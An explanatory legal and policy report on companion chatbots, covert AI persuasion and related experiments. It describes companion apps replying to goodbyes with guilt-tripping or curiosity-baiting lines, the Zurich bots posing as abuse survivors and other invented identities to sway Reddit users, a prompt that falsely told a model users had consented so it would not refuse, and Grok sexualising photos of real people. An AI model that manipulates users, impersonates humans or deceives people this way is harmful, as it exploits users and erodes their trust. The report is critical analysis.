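Older laws against misleading prices may be more useful here. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by California district attorneys over an app whose prices changed depending on whether a customer was inside the store. Such cases depend on what the company led customers to believe. The FTC's reasoning about personalised prices could also apply to random ones, because shoppers who expect everyone to see the same price are mistaken in either case.

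A legislature could also require a shop to offer everyone the same price for the same item at the same time, apart from advertised discounts. Officials could then prove a violation with two screenshots. Retailers would lose a quick way to learn what customers will pay, but they could still vary prices between stores or from week to week, as they did before apps. Instacart's December 2025 promise amounts to the same rule, with an exception for promotions. If the company broke it, the FTC could treat that as deception, whether or not personal data affected the price.

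## Companion chatbots and emotional dependence

Developers design companion chatbots to act as a friend, partner or confidant over time. Replika, one of the best known, has about 2.5 million active users, roughly half of them in a romantic relationship with it (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). A company can hurt such users by changing or withdrawing the companion, or use their attachment to keep them from leaving. Neither practice is clearly illegal in most of the United States.

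### Replika without erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject", including to some users who had paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription.

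Nobody had warned Replika users that their companions would change. On Reddit, they wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some users said their companions had been "lobotomized", and that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts on the main Replika forum. Even after this fivefold rise, such posts made up fewer than one in 150, and people who post on a forum are not typical users. On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had signed up before February restore their old companion.

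De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users, who on average felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. In a further survey, users expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. Some users felt real grief, but nobody knows how many. The researchers recruited the 101 on Replika forums, where the most devoted users gather, and don't claim that the results apply to people in general.

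Part of Luka's conduct was unlawful in Italy. In 2025 the authority fined the company €5 million, partly because it had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had not checked ages properly. But the fine was not for the overnight change to the companions, which hurt adults. Luka had made that change in response to the authority's earlier action to protect children.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

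OpenAI built GPT-4o as a general assistant, but some people used it as a companion. In August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Users called the new model "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

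One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) was "in full grief mode" and wished for "a chance to say goodbye" to a chatbot the user had named Hugh. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) compares Reddit posts about two chatbot changes, one of them to Replika. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often wrote as though they had lost someone. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

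Companies will keep replacing models, because old ones cost money to run and may be less safe. But they could better handle the end of users' relationships with chatbots. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, as they would to a person. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps reply. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps.

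Five of the six apps tried to keep the user talking, in an average of 37.4% of their answers. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never did this, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

The researchers sorted the manipulative answers into six tactics and tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each participant received one reply at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

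| Tactic | Part of the reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative answers in the apps | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Average time stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
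| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers combined tactics.

Every tactic worked, and hinting at something left unsaid worked best. Participants who received that hint sent about 16 times as many messages as the control group and stayed 82 seconds longer. (The paper's figure for messages, "up to 14x", seems to include only the increase.)

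The researchers traced people's extra messages to curiosity and anger and found no sign that enjoyment or guilt played a part. They also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, in some cases reassuring the chatbot. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, appeals to fear of missing out worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so the tactic does not depend on a long relationship.

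Companies that use the cruder tactics may lose customers. When 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, the average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 43 after the fear-of-missing-out message, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. Competition therefore gives companies little reason to drop the fear-of-missing-out message, which works best. In an April 2026 summary of the research, De Freitas reports that people who think a message is meant to manipulate them become less curious, which offers some protection. But he also told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation.

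The experiments show that the wording changes behaviour, but they don't show that it harms anyone. The participants were paid and had no prior relationship with the chatbot. A lonely person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might give in more often or feel worse about leaving, but nobody has tested this. The researchers also don't know whether the apps' developers wrote these tactics into the models' instructions or the models learned them in training, which could matter in court.

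### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the first large trial of how chatbot use affects loneliness and emotional dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot.

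The best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. However, participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. On average, loneliness fell slightly during the study, but so did time with other people. Without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not attribute either change to ChatGPT.

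Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one chatbot that differed in warmth. The researchers created these versions with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations. Participants talked to the chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Those given a version steered to seek a relationship felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. At first they also found the chatbot more engaging than participants with colder versions did, by 11 points, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session.

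The researchers classed 23% of all participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they consider an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one, one more person will show this pattern. But using such a model for a month had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. People became most attached to moderately warm models and were put off by extremely warm ones.

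Other studies have found benefits. De Freitas's review describes experiments in which talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with a human stranger. The relief returned each day for a week but did not build up. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 wrote without prompting that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. But in another trial, people who texted a randomly chosen human peer every day became less lonely than those who texted a chatbot. A 21-day trial with 183 people found that a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with word games, which were more habit-forming.

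Two studies from 2026 suggest that time with chatbots replaces time with people. In one of them, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up an intense relationship with a chatbot reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The links were weak, most of the original group had dropped out, and people with fewer friends may simply turn to chatbots more.

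Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from an experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. The two-week group met more people and became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably change. Most participants used ChatGPT for work rather than company, so the result is weak evidence about how giving up an AI partner would affect someone.

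On this evidence, a companion chatbot probably does the average user little lasting good or harm, though a minority become attached without clear benefit. This makes lawsuits difficult, because a plaintiff has to prove that the chatbot caused his own decline, and evidence of small average effects in other people is not enough.

### Why users have little to sue over

Suppose a man has paid for a companion chatbot for two years and the company changes its personality overnight. He agreed to terms of service, which usually let the company change or end the service at will. If he bought a lifetime subscription the week before, he may be able to get his money back, particularly if advertisements promised the feature he has lost. But he will probably get nothing for his grief, because American courts rarely award damages for distress over a broken contract.

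A claim for intentionally inflicted distress would probably fail too. A jury is unlikely to find it extreme and outrageous for a company to remove sexual content under threat from a regulator, or to replace an old model with a new one. A chatbot's manipulative farewell does target the user's feelings, but the distress it causes is usually far from severe. The claim would be stronger if the company knew that a particular user was fragile and carried on anyway.

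Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, even if the manufacturers were careful. Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Even if it is a product, the doctrine mostly covers bodily injury and property damage, not the loss of a companion chatbot or of the time a user spends talking to one.

A company sued over its chatbot's words could also invoke the First Amendment. A rule against a chatbot telling a user "please don't leave" restricts speech because of its content, and courts treat such rules with suspicion. The government could answer that the message is a misleading sales technique, and that the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. Courts have not settled how far either argument applies to model-generated text.

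It is also unclear whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects chatbot companies. Under that law, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why people generally can't sue Facebook over a user's post. Many lawyers think this immunity doesn't apply to a chatbot, because it generates its own sentences. Justice Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. But users write the descriptions of many characters on Character.AI, and a company could argue that what such a character says comes partly from those users. Section 230 is less relevant when a company withdraws a companion, because users are then complaining about the company's own decision.

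The FTC could call a chatbot's manipulative farewells unfair, but would struggle to show that emotional harm alone is a substantial injury. It has received a complaint that Replika drew users into dependency through misleading claims and manipulative design. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's maker and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The agency has a much stronger case when leaving costs money. That same month Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. No rule comparable to those for subscriptions requires an app to let someone end a conversation easily.

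### Lawsuits over deaths

The lawsuits about people who died after long conversations with chatbots are a separate category because the families allege unlawful conduct, such as selling a defective product and failing to warn of its dangers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot, and in October 2024 his mother sued the chatbot's maker and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no appeals court will review those rulings.

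The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. In October 2026 eight states sued the company under their consumer-protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

These cases could eventually help people with lesser injuries, for example if judges decide that Section 230 does not protect chatbots. But a user who misses GPT-4o, unlike a family that has lost a child, does not have an injury that every court recognises.

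### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems. A regulator would have to prove each element of the ban. Applied to a farewell such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they look like this:

| Element | Is it met? |
|---|---|
| A company markets an AI system in the EU, or someone uses one there | Yes, for any companion app on sale there |
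| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable, and easier to prove if the chatbot had nothing more to say |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, since the user knows about the exit button and can press it at any time |
| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Probably, because the experiments compared people who got the message with people who did not |
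| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Probably not, if the only harm is a minute and a half |

The ban covers effects as well as aims, and the Act's preamble says that the ban can apply even if a company didn't intend to cause significant harm.

The last element, significant harm, is therefore the main obstacle. The preamble explains it as a sufficiently important effect on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and a passage about exploiting vulnerable people also mentions harms that accumulate over time. A regulator could argue that an app which delays a lonely user's bedtime every night for a year does significant harm, even though no single message does. The regulator would need evidence about long-term users, which the farewell experiments don't provide, and the trials of warmer chatbots found no measurable damage to health after a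 month.

A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It would apply to an app that targets children, but it does not list loneliness, and it also applies only where there is significant harm.

The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices may be more useful, because it has no such threshold. It forbids practices that distort an average consumer's decisions about a product, and the European Commission's guidance says these include the decision to keep using a service. A farewell designed to keep a customer in an app could therefore be unlawful even if the customer stayed only a minute longer, though this argument is untested. The directive would be less help to someone whose companion has disappeared, unless the company had misled customers about how long the companion would last.

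### What the American chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers AI systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) notes that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for users who mention suicide. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and have measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

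In September 2026 California replaced its rules for minors with stricter ones. Under Adam's Law, most of which applies from July 2027, operators must find out each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot and submit to independent audits. By default, a child's chatbot must not remember earlier conversations or send notifications.

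By September 2026, 12 states had passed companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all 12 laws require disclosure and a protocol for users at risk of suicide. Most also require operators to take reasonable steps against emotional manipulation and tricks that prolong use, but only for minors.

New York went further in October, when it prohibited 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18, effective 1 January 2027. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that pretend to be sad when young users leave, so legislators evidently had something like the farewell tactics in mind. Brinsa notes that every user gets the child's version until the company establishes that they are an adult. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

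For adults who have proved their age, these laws require little beyond a suicide protocol and disclosure that the chatbot is an AI. An app may generally still tell them "I exist solely for you", and may delete their companion without notice. Disclosure helps people who don't know they are dealing with an AI, such as the Reddit users in the University of Zurich's secret persuasion experiment, but most users of companion apps already know. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that knowing a chatbot is an AI doesn't stop people from responding to it socially.

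### Should adults be free to choose?

Legislators may have deliberately left adults' use of companion chatbots unrestricted. The law lets adults drink, gamble and stay with unsuitable partners, and many people value their AI companions. Young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said that their AI partners understood and supported them, in some cases between therapy sessions. One objection to restricting these products is that the government would be taking comfort away from lonely people because officials find it distasteful. Replika's history supports this objection, since adults lost companions they had chosen and paid for after a regulator intervened to protect children.

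The objection is a good reason not to ban companions, but it does not justify manipulative farewells. Someone who says goodbye has chosen to leave, and the manipulative reply is meant to change their mind. In the farewell experiment, most participants who wrote back were still trying to leave, and the tactics did not make them enjoy the conversation more. A rule against such replies would still let adults talk to a companion for as long as they liked.

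A broader reply is that companions shape the preferences that, on this objection, we should respect. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants who used a relationship-seeking model for a month were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. One man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* stopped taking medication and gave up therapy after his AI companion helped him manage stress. That may have been the right decision, but he made it with help from a product whose maker gains if he relies on it. This reply alone doesn't justify regulation, because novels, advertisements and friends also change what people want, and few would regulate all of them for that reason.

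When a company withdraws a companion, it can't defend the withdrawal as the user's choice, because the company made the decision. Requiring companies to run every old model forever would be expensive, and dangerous if a model turned out to be unsafe. A more reasonable rule would require them to give notice, let users save their conversations and refund the unused part of a subscription. China's internet regulator proposed part of this in December 2025. Its draft rules would require companies to give notice before withdrawing a companion's features, and to end a conversation promptly when the user asks to leave.

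## The University of Zurich's secret persuasion experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, to measure how well AI persuades. The forum's members did not know that AI had written the comments. The researchers broke the forum's rules, went against an ethics committee's advice and may have broken data-protection law, but no law clearly forbade them to pass software off as a person.

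The forum has almost four million members. One member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a symbol called a delta to any comment that changes their view.

### How the system wrote its comments

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft they later withdrew. Software picked out new posts that a language model could answer without recent news, and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. In the first group, the models were given only the post. In the second, they were also given a profile of the poster. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, another model chose the best, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

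The profiles covered gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a model inferred from each user's last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for this model. They included the false claim that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably so that the model would not refuse.

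According to Ho (2025), the researchers began with 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks, leaving 13. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers counted 1,783 comments, but the archive the forum's moderators later released contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the comments in the archive and found that 43% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnic group or a past trauma. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of these comments. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account claimed to be a man whom a 22-year-old woman had abused when he was 15. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man",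 and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to NBC Miami's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage*, one account posing as a human argued against the view that AI should never interact with people on social media.

A researcher read every comment before it went up. After the moderators objected, the researchers said that they had reviewed the comments in question and found nothing deceptive "other than the potential ethical issue of impersonation itself", which was most of what people were complaining about.

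Nobody has documented a lasting injury to any one member. Some members had discussed sexual abuse or racism with bots posing as people, and many were angry when they found out. The harm to the forum may have been greater, because members need to believe a stranger's experience is real before it can change their minds. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

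### Did the comments change people's minds?

The draft gives these success rates:

| Comments | What the writer had to work with | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | The post and a profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, forum style | The post, plus training on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
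| Human | Whatever the member knew | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. But in their own figures, the comments personalised using the profiles did only one percentage point better than the generic ones, which is well within the margin of error.

The high rates partly depend on which posts the researchers counted. They replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out posts that were no longer on the forum. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments across the whole experiment, or 7.7%. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 478 posts produced around 70 of those deltas, and the other 1,300 or so comments succeeded only about 5% of the time. Leaving out deleted posts is defensible, since people who delete a post may never award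 a delta. But the comparison is fair only if the researchers did the same for the human comments, and they don't say whether they did.

The human average also includes hasty replies, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16. The researchers tried to address this by comparing the system with individual members, and the personalised version beat 98% of the forum's most successful debaters. But those debaters were presumably mostly limited to their own experiences, while the system could invent whatever experience suited the argument. The experiment did not compare comments that used a false identity with comments that didn't, so we can't tell how much of the system's success came from lies rather than better arguments.

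A delta is also weak evidence of a changed mind, because a poster may award one out of politeness and hold the same opinion a week later. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers did not control for posters who were bots or trolls. The AI comments probably earned deltas more often than the average human comment, since even 7.7% is nearly three times the human rate, but the claim of a sixfold advantage is much less certain.

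### What the ethics committee advised

In April 2024 the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences was asked to review a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the project had four studies, one of which would use AI in online forums. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants "as much as possible" and comply fully with the platform's rules.

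The researchers told nobody on the forum about the experiment until they had finished, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The moderators complained that the ethics committee had never reviewed the switch to personalised arguments. The draft nevertheless describes the study as approved by the university's ethics committee. The university says that the committee only makes recommendations, which are not legally binding, and that researchers are responsible for their own projects.

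The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. By then the university had formally warned the principal investigator, but it had also told the moderators that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Within days, after widespread criticism, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The university promised an investigation and stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before experiments begin.

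According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the experiment was not its project because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started it only afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning and with a draft that relied on the university's ethics review. The university does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

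### Which laws might have applied

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. In the same statement, he cited research norms, human rights norms and Reddit's user agreement and rules, but no statute. Reddit does not appear to have filed a lawsuit.

The researchers almost certainly broke their contract with Reddit, because its rules forbid misleading impersonation. Reddit could sue over that, though it might struggle to prove a financial loss. The members they deceived usually could not sue, because the contract was between Reddit and the researchers. Breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C. held that academics who planned to create fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination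 would not break the federal computer hacking law by violating the sites' terms.

Switzerland's Human Research Act requires approval by an official ethics committee and, with exceptions, informed consent. But it covers only research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. A study of whether people change their minds about teachers' pay almost certainly falls outside it. Only a faculty committee reviewed the project, and it could not stop it.

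The researchers are most vulnerable under data-protection law, where their legal position is unresolved. Zurich's cantonal law binds the university as a public body, whereas private individuals fall under the federal Data Protection Act. The canton's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university or private individuals had conducted the research. She had not opened a formal investigation, but she was concerned that the profiling might have violated the law.

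If the federal Act applies, the researchers have two possible defences. People who have made their data generally accessible usually can't object when others use it, and the Act is lenient towards research whose purpose does not relate to specific persons. Both defences would probably cover a study that only read old posts, but they fit the profiles badly. Members had published their posts, but not conclusions about their ethnicity and politics, which the Act treats as sensitive data. The research defence is also a poor fit because the system used each profile on the person it described.

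The GDPR may also apply, because it covers organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's stricter conditions for sensitive data also cover data that only indirectly reveal a sensitive trait, such as ethnicity or political views. Researchers can sometimes use sensitive data without consent, but only under a law that provides safeguards for the people concerned. A forum member in Germany would therefore have a stronger complaint than one in most American states, where the exclusion for publicly available information might defeat the complaint.

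None of this covers members whose profiles the system never compiled. They were only deceived, and lying to strangers is mostly legal. Swiss criminal law has punished the misuse of another person's identity since 2023, but the researchers used invented identities. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. California forbids passing off a bot as human, but only if the purpose is to sell something or to influence a vote in an election. The EU AI Act's disclosure duty did not yet apply during the experiment, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

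For the members who were only deceived, the harm was therefore probably lawful. For those whom the system profiled, it is disputed.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Facebook ran the best-known earlier experiment on unwitting social media users. For one week in January 2012, it altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. For comparison groups, Facebook hid friends' posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in what everyone in the experiment wrote. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014.

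People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote. The largest effect in the study was about 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly 2% of how far a typical person differs from the average. An effect that small would be too small to notice in any one person, and a count of words is only a rough guide to mood. The study caused outrage mainly because Facebook had tried to make people sadder without asking them.

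An American university would normally have needed an ethics board's approval for such an experiment. The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, requires informed consent unless a board waives it. But it covers only research that a federal agency conducts or funds, and Facebook paid for this study itself. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal published an expression of concern about the lack of consent, but accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

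Maryland might have been an exception, because its state law extends the Common Rule to all research on people, whoever pays for it. In 2014, two law professors asked the state's attorney general to act against Facebook, but no case is known to have followed.

Companies can run experiments like this as ordinary product testing, much as Instacart tested prices. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid revealed that it had told some badly matched pairs that they were excellent matches, to see whether they would get on. The public learned about both experiments only because the companies chose to talk about them. Rules that applied only to published research would give companies a reason to keep their experiments secret.

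The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defends such tests by pointing out that a company may impose either of two designs on everyone without testing it, and that people object only when it compares them. This argument is good when both designs are reasonable guesses at what users want, but weaker when a company deliberately makes a product worse for some people, as OkCupid did. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about its study the wrong way. A 2024 Minnesota statute would at least make such tests more visible. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research cites the statute as a model for transparency.

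### Could the researchers have asked first?

The Zurich researchers argued that the public needs to know how persuasive AI is in real conditions, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". Most earlier experiments had used paid participants who knew they were being observed. Propagandists would not ask for consent, so experiments on people who have given it may miss the danger.

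Professional ethics allows research without prior consent under certain conditions, which the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst lists in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the intrusion. Afterwards, the researchers must explain themselves to the participants and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as someone who wants to study pupils must first ask the school. She thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk.

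The researchers' case is weakest on the condition that no other method will do. OpenAI had already tested its models by having them answer old posts from a downloaded copy of r/changemyview and asking human testers to compare the answers with those of real members. This method deceives nobody, although a tester's opinion of an argument is a poor measure of whether it would change the poster's mind. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand, so a trial with volunteers from the forum might have been possible.

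Telling people they are talking to an AI may not spoil the result. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment with 955 people in which a model argued against beliefs that most experts would reject. The model persuaded people whether or not they knew it was an AI. But the participants had signed up for a study, and members of a forum that bans undisclosed AI might react differently.

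### What studies with consent have found

Researchers have since tested covert persuasion on people who agreed to take part. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. The participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but not on which topic. For eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

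The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a referendum on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%, though the 1% estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The covert version had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject come up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When it did mention basic income, its passing remarks were much less persuasive than a full argument. People who used this version were also slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company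 could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, but users would then be more likely to notice.

*AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) summarises two large studies, conducted with participants' consent, in which chatbots changed political opinions mainly by supplying many factual claims, some of them false, rather than by tailoring arguments to the person. This supports the Zurich finding that personalised comments on Reddit had only a tiny advantage.

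The low figure from Velez and colleagues doesn't refute the high rates in the Zurich draft, because the two experiments concealed different things. The chatbot's users knew that they were talking to an AI but not what it was trying to persuade them of. Members of r/changemyview expected every reply to try to change their minds, but didn't know that software had written the Zurich replies. They had also asked for counterarguments, so the Zurich system could start arguing immediately. Its success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well AI could persuade people who have not invited an argument.

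## Grok's sexualised edits of ordinary photographs

On 29 December 2025, the social network X gave its users a quick way to edit photographs with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users soon began telling Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and it published the results in its replies. Most of the people in the photographs were women, and some were children.

Sexual images of children, whether photographed or made with AI, are illegal in every country discussed below, so they are not lawful harm. Sharing a nude deepfake (a realistic fake picture, video or recording) of an adult without consent is now a crime in many places. But most of the new laws probably don't cover a photograph of a clothed adult that Grok edited to show them in a bikini.

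### Estimates of scale

The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images from an 11-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group used AI to help classify the sample and found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, suggesting a total of about 3 million.

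The two estimates are closer than they look, because the CCDH also counted images of men and children. Almost two million of its images showed women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The CCDH estimated that about 23,000 showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That estimate is based on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

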